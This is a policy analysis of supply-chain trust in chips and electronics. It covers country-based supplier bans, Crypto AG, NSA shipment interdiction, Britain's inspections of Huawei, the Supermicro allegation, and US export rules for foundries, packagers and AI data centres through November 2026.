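A ban like Section 5949 treats a supplier's nationality or ownership as evidence about its products. The known cases of tampering are too few to show whether suppliers from some countries tamper with products more often than others. They are more useful for judging the narrower claim that a government with power over a supplier can use the supplier's products against the buyer.

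### The case for judging by country

The argument that a state could compel its suppliers usually starts from China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to help with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. According to a summary by China Justice Observer, intelligence departments may also require them to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation".

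Lawyers disagree about what this obliges a manufacturer to do. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law lets the state order a company to install backdoors. The phrase "in accordance with the law" gives that view some support, because it seems to limit the duty. But WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* says that the intelligence law repeatedly obliges organisations to help with a wide range of intelligence work, whereas China's earlier Counterespionage Law mainly tells them to prevent spying. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers that the wording matters less than whether a company could resist officials who went beyond it. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, says that the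 law codifies existing practice. If that is right, a narrow reading of Article 7 should not reassure a foreign buyer much, because officials expected cooperation before the law existed.

Other states have similar powers. Levite's *ICT Supply Chain Integrity* (2019), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions a Russian law that makes companies hand over decryption keys and an Australian law that many people interpret as allowing the government to demand access to encrypted communications. Such a law is therefore not enough reason to exclude a country's suppliers. The buyer also has to judge which governments would want to use their powers against it.

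That judgement has to hold for years, because a server bought while two countries are on good terms may still be running after relations worsen. Levite points out that secret access takes time to set up and may fail, so states have a strong incentive to plant it long before they decide to use it.

Inspection also can't cover future updates. A laboratory might approve a GPU's firmware in March, and the maker could issue a different version in April. In 2017 attackers took over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to spread the NotPetya malware. The malware caused as much as $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate that Levite cites. A government that could give orders to the software's maker could have spread malware the same way without breaking in.

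The argument about updates applies to some custodians much more than others. NVIDIA issues firmware for the B300 long after the sale, so a government with power over NVIDIA would have a way into the machine throughout its life. TSMC can't alter a chip's transistors after shipping, so a government would have to order that tampering before delivery, and inspectors could at least look for the result. Section 5949 names a foundry and two memory makers, whose access mostly ends at delivery, so the risk of a hostile update is a weak reason for banning them.

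### The case against

Suppliers from approved countries also make insecure products. Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws disclosed in 2018, affected processors from Intel and AMD, both American companies. Outsiders can also compromise a sound supplier, and checking the supplier's nationality would not reveal this. Levite describes a hacking group that allegedly broke into three European makers of industrial control systems in 2013 and 2014, after which hundreds of customers installed altered software.

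Many products also come from more than one country. Schneier (2018), in *Chinese Supply Chain Hardware Attack*, argues that the industry is thoroughly international and that anyone involved in making a product can subvert it. A B300 has an American designer, a Taiwanese foundry and memory that may come from South Korea. A rule could be based on where a company has its headquarters, where its factory is or who owns it, and each version would allow some products that another would block.

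Companies can also change their ownership on paper, or hide it. And the buyer's allies may be the ones tampering with the product. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and used it to sell rigged encryption machines to other governments, including allies.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company, according to *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation (Miller, 2020). The CIA and NSA, with their German partners, influenced hiring, weakened the machines' encryption and chose which countries to sell to. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Germans left in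 the early 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018.

The evidence is very good. Miller used a 96-page internal CIA history and a parallel German account, and neither US nor German officials disputed that the documents were genuine. A Swiss parliamentary committee then investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2020), finds that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The committee also had a copy of the CIA history. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the findings, says that information from Swiss intelligence confirmed the history was authentic, although the history contained small mistakes about Switzerland.

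A customer who judged Crypto by its registered country would have seen a company from a neutral state. Checking its ownership would have been sensible, but a rule based on the ultimate parent works only if someone can identify the parent, and a customer probably could not have. Liechtenstein's secrecy laws concealed the shareholders, and Swiss federal police failed to identify them when they investigated in 1994 and 1995, although a few people in Swiss intelligence already knew who they were.

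The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto, because they correctly suspected that it had ties to the West. Their experience is good evidence for considering who might control a supplier, but it gives little support for relying on where the supplier is registered.

Sometime between 2002 and 2008, Swiss officials learned that a second Swiss manufacturer, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, had sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies. The committee nevertheless advised the government not to buy encryption equipment abroad. It believed that Crypto had never supplied weak devices to Swiss authorities, partly because officials could inspect the machines and influence their design. It thought such access was possible only with suppliers that developed and made their products in Switzerland. On this reasoning, a domestic supplier is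 safer mainly because the buyer can examine its work, and the Omnisec case shows that such a supplier can still sell insecure devices when a check fails or comes too late.

### Interception in transit

A state can also alter a product without the maker's help. The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal newsletter, describes how the agency and its partners intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to foreign targets. At a secret location, staff installed "beacon implants", which later contacted the NSA over the internet. They then repacked the equipment and sent it on.

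In one case, the equipment was for Syria's state telecoms company. The implant made contact after several months, and the agency discovered that the country's mobile-phone network used the same equipment. The agency could then collect records of who called whom and where they were. The article calls these operations some of the most productive its unit carried out.

The NSA article became public in May 2014. It is strong evidence that the agency used the method, since the author was writing for colleagues who could have checked. It is weaker evidence of how well the method worked, because the author managed the unit and had reason to praise its work, and the article doesn't give the number of operations. *Core Secrets*, by Maass, describes further leaked documents suggesting that undercover agents abroad may have carried out some of this work.

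After reports that the NSA had intercepted its products, Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, said it didn't work with any government to weaken them, according to TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers*. Both accounts can be true, because an agency with access to a package doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation to intercept it. The shipping route may matter more here than the maker's nationality. A foreign buyer who avoided American brands could still receive an altered machine if it passed through a place where American agents could reach it.

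### Ten years of inspecting Huawei

For many years Britain inspected Huawei's telecoms equipment instead of banning it outright. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, decided which products they examined. From 2014 an oversight board published yearly reports, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

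The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, which few buyers of any equipment can do, and they found many problems. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), which covers work done in 2018, was the first report to describe these problems at length as systematic. The table also draws on the board's *annual report 2020* (2020) and *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

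| Year of work | Products evaluated | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; "serious and systematic defects" in engineering |
| 2019 | 42 | Significantly more vulnerabilities, some so serious that phone and internet companies had to take "extraordinary action" |
| 2020 | 24, in a year of lockdowns | "No overall improvement" in quality, though Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported |

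Many of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords and code that let an outsider crash a device. The 2019 report says a range of attackers could exploit them, but the NCSC did not believe the flaws resulted from Chinese state interference. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* gives the same conclusion for the following year. IT World Canada notes that the 2021 report doesn't say whether the inspectors found any backdoors.

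This is fairly good evidence against an obvious backdoor in the products they examined, but much weaker evidence against a well-hidden one. The centre had fewer than 40 staff, and in 2019 it had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because four phone companies used different software. A backdoor could also be hidden very effectively by making it look like an ordinary bug.

For years the inspectors couldn't be sure that the code they read was the code running in British networks. To check, they had to build the software from its source and show that the result was equivalent to Huawei's version. In 2018 Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this. By the end of 2019 they had shown this equivalence for eight builds, but the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain this.

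The reports do show that British officials had a reason to restrict Huawei other than its nationality. Its software was poor, and any capable attacker could have exploited it. A rule based only on country would have led to a similar decision about Huawei, but it wouldn't have revealed the defects in Huawei's software or similar ones in equipment from a friendly country.

Sanctions based on country and ownership also made the inspections harder. The US put Huawei and its British subsidiary on the Entity List in May 2019, which delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools and led Huawei to replace American components with parts the inspectors didn't know. When the US tightened its rules in 2020, the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying some products because it might no longer be able to give enough assurance about them.

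The centre escaped the sanctions in November 2020 by moving, with the NCSC's agreement, to a new legal owner, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List. Huawei remained the indirect parent, and the controls on the centre's independence stayed the same. The move was open and had a good purpose, but a company with something to hide could try the same thing. Section 5949 covers affiliates and successors to prevent this, though officials would still have to discover the connection.

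### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made in China for Supermicro, the American company whose servers later featured in the diversion case. The altered boards allegedly reached more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. According to ITPro's *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration*, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC saw no reason to doubt them. SecurityWeek reports that an outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a representative sample of motherboards, including the type in Bloomberg's pictures, and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The firm also tested versions sold to Apple and Amazon, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). The results are useful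 evidence against widespread tampering, but Supermicro paid for the tests, and a sample could easily miss a few compromised boards meant for particular customers.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* summarises its claim, based on 14 former officials, that federal investigators had examined Chinese exploitation of Supermicro's products for years. The FBI had allegedly begun monitoring a small group of the company's workers around 2012. An investigation shows that officials were suspicious, but it doesn't show that they found a malicious chip. Some of the technical evidence was also second-hand. In the article, reproduced in Proteus Cyber's *The Long Hack*, a named source, Janke, describes analysis by two companies that couldn't discuss it publicly. Supermicro replied that neither it nor its outside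 investigators had ever found a malicious chip, and that no customer or government agency had told it of one.

Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered such an attack plausible but didn't believe the report. He argued that if spies had altered motherboards in large numbers, somebody would have published a photograph of a real implant, and that there were easier ways to get into network equipment. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board since, so the allegation shouldn't count as a confirmed case. But doubts about this story don't settle whether Chinese hardware tampering happens, because The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* reports that classified documents treat it as a real danger.

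Even if the story were true, a buyer judging by country would have rejected the boards only by checking where they were made, which would also have meant rejecting a huge number of harmless ones. A buyer who checked the company's headquarters would have accepted the boards, because Supermicro is based in California.

### Why there are so few confirmed cases

If spies altered 20 of a million servers sold worldwide and half of the alterations came to light, the public would learn of ten cases. It would also learn of ten if spies altered 1,000 and only 1% came to light. A short list of confirmed cases therefore can't show whether attacks are rare or inspectors are missing them.

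There are good reasons to suspect they miss a lot. Levite says the scale of state tampering is practically impossible to assess, because agencies keep it secret and a deliberate weakness may look exactly like a programmer's mistake. Crypto's customers used rigged machines for decades, and the full story came out through internal documents. The NSA's interceptions also became public through a leak. However, neither case involved a hardware Trojan hidden in the circuitry of a mass-produced chip. Attackers may seldom use those if weak software or an implant added during shipping is enough.

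If attacks are rare, broad bans impose high costs for little protection, and buyers would gain more by dealing with counterfeits, poor firmware and unreliable supply. If attacks are common but hidden, a clean record doesn't show that a supplier is safe. Buyers would then need better inspection and systems that limit the harm one compromised part can do. Excluding suppliers could also help if the buyer could tell which states were likely to attack it, but it wouldn't prevent attacks through the remaining suppliers.

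The confirmed cases don't show which states tamper most. The best evidence concerns American and West German agencies because journalists obtained those agencies' documents. Comparable files from Chinese or Russian agencies might show as much tampering or more.

A country's power over a supplier is a reason for caution, but it doesn't predict that a particular product is compromised. Caution is easiest to justify for weapons systems, where a hidden backdoor could lead to deaths, and for products that the supplier can still access remotely after delivery. It is harder to justify for a cheap part that never receives updates and that a laboratory could inspect.

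### Judging suppliers by what they do

Levite proposes holding suppliers and governments from every country to the same obligations. The proposal came out of interviews with officials and company executives in the US, Europe, China and Israel. Governments would promise not to tamper with whole product lines, which Levite calls "systemic" intervention, and not to stop companies from supporting equipment they had already sold. Companies would refuse to help any government weaken their products systematically. They would also let customers inspect the products and switch off remote access.

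Outsiders would need ways to check these promises. Levite suggests tracing components back to their origin and setting up an independent body of experts to examine suspicious flaws. The experts would decide whether deliberate tampering was plausible, without having to prove it. Levite argues that checks don't have to catch every attack, as long as attackers can't count on going unnoticed. Governments could enforce the obligations by refusing contracts to suppliers that broke them.

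The proposal would still allow a government to spy through a "discrete" intervention, such as an implant in one product for a specific target. The NSA's interception of equipment for Syria might qualify, so the proposal would do little to reassure a buyer who expects to be a target. Crypto AG would be harder to classify, because its owners weakened machines for many countries but apparently not for Switzerland. Levite accepts that there are grey areas when tampering affects every copy of a product sold only to certain customers.

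The most serious objection is that a supplier under orders can't keep its promises. Levite concedes that governments can force companies on their soil to comply, and suggests that companies tell foreign customers when an order from home conflicts with their contracts or the customers' laws. But an order to tamper would almost certainly be secret, and Article 7 of China's law requires organisations to protect such secrets. A Chinese company would have to break the law at home to warn its customers abroad. Crypto AG's owners would have signed any pledge, and the salesman Iran arrested in 1992 didn't know he was selling rigged machines.

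Some obligations would still protect a buyer because they limit what the supplier can do. If a data centre can block remote access and install only firmware that an independent laboratory has built from source, a government can't use the GPU's maker to install a new version unnoticed. The laboratory could still miss a backdoor, and the chip itself could contain one. Technical controls also couldn't make a company deliver next year's chips if its government had forbidden the sale.

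## How does the United States decide which chip designers and packagers to believe?

A company that can't legally buy an AI chip may try to get one made under another company's name. In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had manufactured a key die in the Ascend 910B and 910C, AI processors from the Chinese company Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products, then passed them to Huawei.

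In an August letter to the head of BIS, the US export-control agency, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) put the scale at millions of dies, from wafers worth roughly $500 million. Both figures are outside estimates from the research newsletter SemiAnalysis. According to the letter, TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns and could face a $1 billion penalty.

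### What a foundry can learn from an order

American export rules apply to TSMC's plants in Taiwan because those plants use American technology, software and tools. Whether a chip counts as a controlled AI chip depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations it can do per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Before 2025, foundries relied heavily on customers for this figure.

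BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had trouble checking a chip's performance. A foundry has the design file, but its contract may forbid analysing it, and performance is hard to work out from a layout. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may also not know what the die will be combined with.

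In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. If a customer ordered dies with 45 billion transistors each and had a packager join two of them with HBM, the finished product would have 90 billion, but a foundry that saw only the single die would have had no reason to stop. BIS also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a licence.

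BIS therefore looked for facts that a manufacturer could verify without relying on the customer's word. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can work with the packager to estimate how many transistors the finished package contains.

### Guilty until somebody vouches for it

The resulting regulation, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, and any others with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs. When a foundry or an OSAT ships one of these, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip meant for data centres, even if the customer says it is for a phone. Other companies in the supply chain don't have to make this presumption.

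The foundry or packager (OSAT) can overcome the presumption if a party trusted by the United States vouches for the chip. That party can be the chip's designer, the foundry itself or the packager.

BIS accepts a chip designer's word if the designer is on its list of "approved" designers. The first list had 33 companies, most of them American, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Boeing and Tesla. MediaTek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan and Nokia of Finland were among the few foreign ones. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, if an approved designer attests that its chip falls below the performance threshold, the number of transistors doesn't matter.

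NVIDIA could not truthfully say this about a B300, but its approved status helps in another way. A licence exception lets companies send controlled chips to private firms for development, production or storage, as long as the recipient, its headquarters and its ultimate parent are all outside Macau and Country Group D:5. Since January 2025, the exception has covered advanced AI chips only if their designer is approved or "authorized".

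Authorised designers are companies that are not on BIS's approved list but whose statements about their chips BIS accepts for now. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in Group A:1 or A:5, and neither they nor their ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The report includes product names, quantities and a vetting form. The form includes questions such as whether the designer seems to be a legitimate business, whether it is on a US restricted-party list, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone appears to be overpaying. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before going ahead.

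If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, somebody has to count transistors. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise an approved OSAT can do it. The first list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. In either case, the finished package must pass one of these tests:

- It has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM.
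- It has no HBM and fewer than 35 billion transistors, if the shipment takes place in 2027.
- It has no HBM and fewer than 40 billion transistors, if the shipment takes place in 2029 or later.

BIS gives no separate figure for 2028 in its explanation of the rule.

To calculate a package's transistor count, the company multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results.

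### One chip, two packagers

Suppose that in 2025 a Malaysian start-up that is neither approved nor authorised orders a chip for analysing medical images. TSMC makes the 200-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 140 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the chip has 28 billion transistors.

If the start-up chose ASE to package the chip, ASE could attest that the finished package would have fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC could then ship the wafers to ASE without treating them as AI chips.

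If the start-up chose a cheaper packager that wasn't on the list, that packager's statement would not count, even though the chip would still have 28 billion transistors. Even if the start-up had told the truth, TSMC would have to either treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and obtain a licence, or offer to do the packaging itself.

If the start-up wanted two of these dies in one package, ASE could not vouch for the product, because the count would be 56 billion. At the same density, the B300's two compute dies would come to about 224 billion.

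The rule would probably have made Sophgo's deception much harder. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC or a listed packager would have had to see the product in its final form, and lying to TSMC about the chip's performance would not have been enough.

### How a company gets on the lists

The End-User Review Committee, which represents several government agencies, decides who is approved. Applicants describe their ownership and how they keep records, and certify that they will follow the rules. They must have designed, packaged or tested chips already, or have credible plans to do so. BIS lists the factors that the committee considers, which include:

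- the company's record of complying with US export controls and of dealing only with appropriate end uses
- any information that raises questions about who owns it
- where it has its headquarters and main operations, and how good that country's own export controls are
- its ability to prevent the misuse and diversion of computing resources
- its history of trading in chips and its relationships with other companies
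- whether officials need to visit its site before approving it

Approved companies have to report important changes promptly, and the government can suspend or remove them. In deciding which companies to approve, the government weighs a set of factors, with no published score that a company has to reach, and a site visit is optional. To draw up the first list of OSATs, BIS identified companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries that were already handling advanced logic chips, then vetted them using public sources and other information available to the government. A foundry that accepts an approved packager's count is relying on that vetting, which is an example of what NIST calls mediated trust.

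The committee can't approve a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, however good its record. BIS's reason is that such companies are "at risk of facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries in order to gain access to advanced manufacturing.

Using nationality to decide whose account of a chip to believe makes more sense than treating it as a sign that a product contains a backdoor. The company's own answer decides whether it gets the chip, so a Chinese designer that wants a restricted chip has a motive to understate the chip's performance, with or without an order from the state. But a bar on Chinese companies also excludes those that would have answered honestly, and a front company may hide its ultimate parent, as Crypto AG did.

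A good compliance record evidently doesn't have to be spotless. The first list of approved OSATs included GlobalFoundries, about two months after it was fined over the SJ Semiconductor shipments, and TSMC, three months after its dies were discovered in Huawei's processors. Including them is defensible, because GlobalFoundries had reported its own mistake, Sophgo had deceived TSMC, and neither case suggests that the company would lie about a transistor count. Leaving TSMC off would also have been almost impossible in practice, since it packages many of the most advanced American chips.

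### What the chip industry objected to

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American industry by revenue, accepted the need for export controls but asked for several changes to the rule.

The association wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. But ten dies of nine billion transistors each could be combined into a package with 90 billion. The association also offered a narrower exemption that would not cover chips with HBM or with connections for joining dies, which would remove much of the risk.

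The association's case for exempting prototypes is stronger. Designers often share a "multi-project wafer" to test their chips cheaply, and each gets only a few hundred dies. It suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer on each production run. At 600 dies a run, a smuggler would need about 1,667 runs to collect a million dies. Huawei reportedly received several million. BIS would still have to watch for groups of front companies that each ordered the maximum.

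The association also pointed out a timing problem. A foundry needs the OSAT's statement about the finished package before shipping the wafers, so the OSAT can only describe what it plans to build. This makes the check weaker but not worthless, because the OSAT has to overcome the same presumption when it ships the finished chip, and by then it can see whether the plan was accurate.

Another request was to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only make manufacturing more even. BIS's formula uses the area of the die and how many transistors the process could fit into it, so what each transistor does makes no difference to the count. Some chips near the limit will fail the test as a result. But a designer can't lower the count by claiming that a few billion of its transistors are dummies, which the foundry could check only by studying the design.

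BIS had answered the general complaint about cost when it issued the rule. It explained that companies had asked for clearer instructions, and that a transistor limit is easier to apply than a duty to investigate suspicious orders. It expected most designers to go ahead without a licence, because the great majority of foundries' revenue comes from Taiwan and the partner countries. It made foundries responsible for the reports because so few companies can make these chips. A company that failed to get on a list would face no new restriction for having applied.

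That reply doesn't deal with prototypes or the timing of the OSAT's statement. BIS amended the rule in April 2026 but granted none of the requested exemptions and changed only a deadline.

### A deadline moved and a rule in doubt

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval to keep it, and would have lost it 180 days after applying if BIS had not approved them by then. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued six days before the change was due, postponed it to 31 December 2026. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last day of the year could remain authorised without approval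 until 29 June 2027.

A more serious problem had arisen in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in January. The separate Foundry Due Diligence Rule depended on that system. It required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was an AI chip, but the worldwide licence requirement for AI chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. If that requirement was not enforced, a foundry could argue that it was free to send unpackaged dies to an unlisted designer in, for example, Malaysia, even if it presumed that they were AI chips.

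BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) cleared up part of the confusion by confirming that exporters still needed a licence, as they had since 2023, to supply companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the companies themselves were. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule therefore affected only transactions that didn't involve such companies.

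This was little help against a front company, which would claim to have no Chinese parent. The House Select Committee on China warned in its August letter that if foundries decided they no longer needed licences, another case like Sophgo's would become much more likely. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule. It asked BIS either to confirm in guidance that the rule was in force or to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate licence requirement for foundries. It also asked whether BIS had found any diversion by companies that ignored the rule.

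### The routes that closed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced logic chips and makes it harder to overcome. Foundries can therefore no longer treat the presumption as having lapsed with the earlier rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work. Most of the rule concerns data centres and the countries that may receive AI chips.

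The change for foundries depends on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For designers in certain countries, a transistor count by the foundry that packages the chip or by an approved OSAT no longer overcomes the presumption, which now stands unless the designer itself is approved or authorised.

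The affected countries are those in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns under US rules.

The Malaysian start-up's 28-billion-transistor chip would now fail even with ASE as its packager, because Malaysia isn't a partner country and the start-up therefore can't be an authorised designer. It would have to apply for approval. Until it was on the approved list, TSMC would have to treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and would need a licence to send it to Malaysia. The committee can't approve a designer with a Chinese parent company at all.

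| Designer | Who could vouch for its chip before 19 November 2026 | Who can vouch now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The designer | The designer |
| Unlisted, based in Taiwan or a partner country, with no parent in an affected country | The designer, if authorised; a foundry or approved OSAT that counts the transistors | The same, but authorised status becomes temporary after 31 December |
| Unlisted, Malaysian | A foundry or approved OSAT that counts the transistors | Nobody, until BIS approves the designer |
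| Unlisted, with a Chinese parent | A foundry or approved OSAT that counts the transistors | Nobody |

BIS says the purpose of checking designers is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. An honest packager's count is accurate whoever designed the chip, but it covers only one package. The suspected trick is that a Chinese-funded company in Southeast Asia divides its design into chips that each stay below the limit, then has them made in South Korea or Taiwan. The buyer could connect many such chips on a board or in a rack. Checking the designer is a reasonable response, since no check on a single chip would reveal the plan.

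There is little public evidence of how often this happens. In 2025, BIS cited press reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The same month, it added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, partly because of "a risk of diversion to Huawei", as quoted by WilmerHale. Neither the press reports nor the listings show how many designers in Brazil or Thailand are fronts.

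The burden falls mainly on small designers, which, according to 이, were the main users of the routes that have closed. A Thai company designing an advanced chip for cars now needs Washington's approval even if the chip has only five billion transistors. Packagers may also lose business. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean, and their approval no longer helps a customer in an affected country.

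American companies could have difficulties too. In 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that a parent's approval also covers its wholly owned subsidiaries. The answer matters more now because an American company's design subsidiary in Singapore can no longer fall back on a packager's count. The November rule is interim, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

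## Who can be trusted to receive and operate AI chips?

A government that lets a company buy AI chips is relying on what the company will do later. The company might obey its licence for two years and then resell the chips, rent them to a customer it had promised to refuse, or come under new owners with other plans. A laboratory could in principle find out whether a foundry made a chip honestly, because that work is finished when the chip ships. A check on the day of sale can't show what a buyer will do afterwards, so officials have to keep checking for as long as the chips are worth having.

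They need to know who is using the chips as well as where the chips are. A B300 can stay in the Malaysian data centre named on its licence while an excluded company in Shanghai uses it over the internet.

### Vetting a data centre in advance

Exporters normally apply for a licence for each sale. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS vets the buyer once, and American suppliers can then ship to it under a general authorisation, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) explains. BIS opened the programme to data centres in specified countries on 2 October 2024. *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says BIS wanted high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at sites that house advanced AI systems, and less paperwork for exporters.

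An applicant has to disclose who owns it, how it protects its buildings and networks, and how it screens the customers who will use its computing power. Once approved, it has to report to BIS and admit American inspectors. These requirements make up for one another's weaknesses. Guards and locks may stop someone from carrying a server away, but they don't stop a customer from misusing it remotely. Customer screening works only if the operator wants to turn bad customers away, which is one reason to ask about its owners. The application describes the company only at the time it applies, so officials need the reports and inspections to find out whether it has changed.

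Approval also gives the operator a reason not to cheat. A company that plans to buy chips for years could lose all its future deliveries if inspectors catch it, whereas a front company set up for a single purchase risks very little. The threat is weaker once an operator has all the chips it wants.

It is unclear how much of the data-centre scheme survives. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the scheme three months after it began, in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and has since rescinded most of that rule. Operators would need to ask BIS whether they can still apply.

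American policy doesn't exclude every Chinese buyer either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on some chip exports in January 2026, and officials now allow NVIDIA's H200, a GPU one generation older than Blackwell, into China case by case.

### Five countries and an American exemption

The interim rule of 19 November 2026 that tightened checks on foundries' customers also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The commerce secretary had determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching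 China, partly through Southeast Asia, which gives some outside support for including the Southeast Asian countries.

Buyers with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence, according to Morrison Foerster, although the exporter has to report the sale. A Malaysian cloud company in Johor may therefore need a licence for the same B300s that a nearby American competitor can buy without one.

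The practical argument for the exemption is that an American company has executives and property within reach of American courts, so it has more reason to fear punishment. But an American headquarters doesn't guarantee honest staff, and smugglers now have a reason to set up or buy an American company. The exporters' reports will help against this only if BIS follows them up.

When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed several licence exceptions and the control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

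### Renting instead of buying

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't import an AI chip could often rent one abroad. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told the House that physical export controls didn't apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access, and BIS has now issued its own rule.

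Exporters anywhere now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. The control also applies when an operator that already has the chips starts using them in this way. The American exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so the control on remote access would still apply to an American cloud company with large Chinese customers.

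"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). An operator would cross the threshold with about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. A B300 can do about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 60,000, so an operator would reach the threshold with 200 of them, which would fit in three of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

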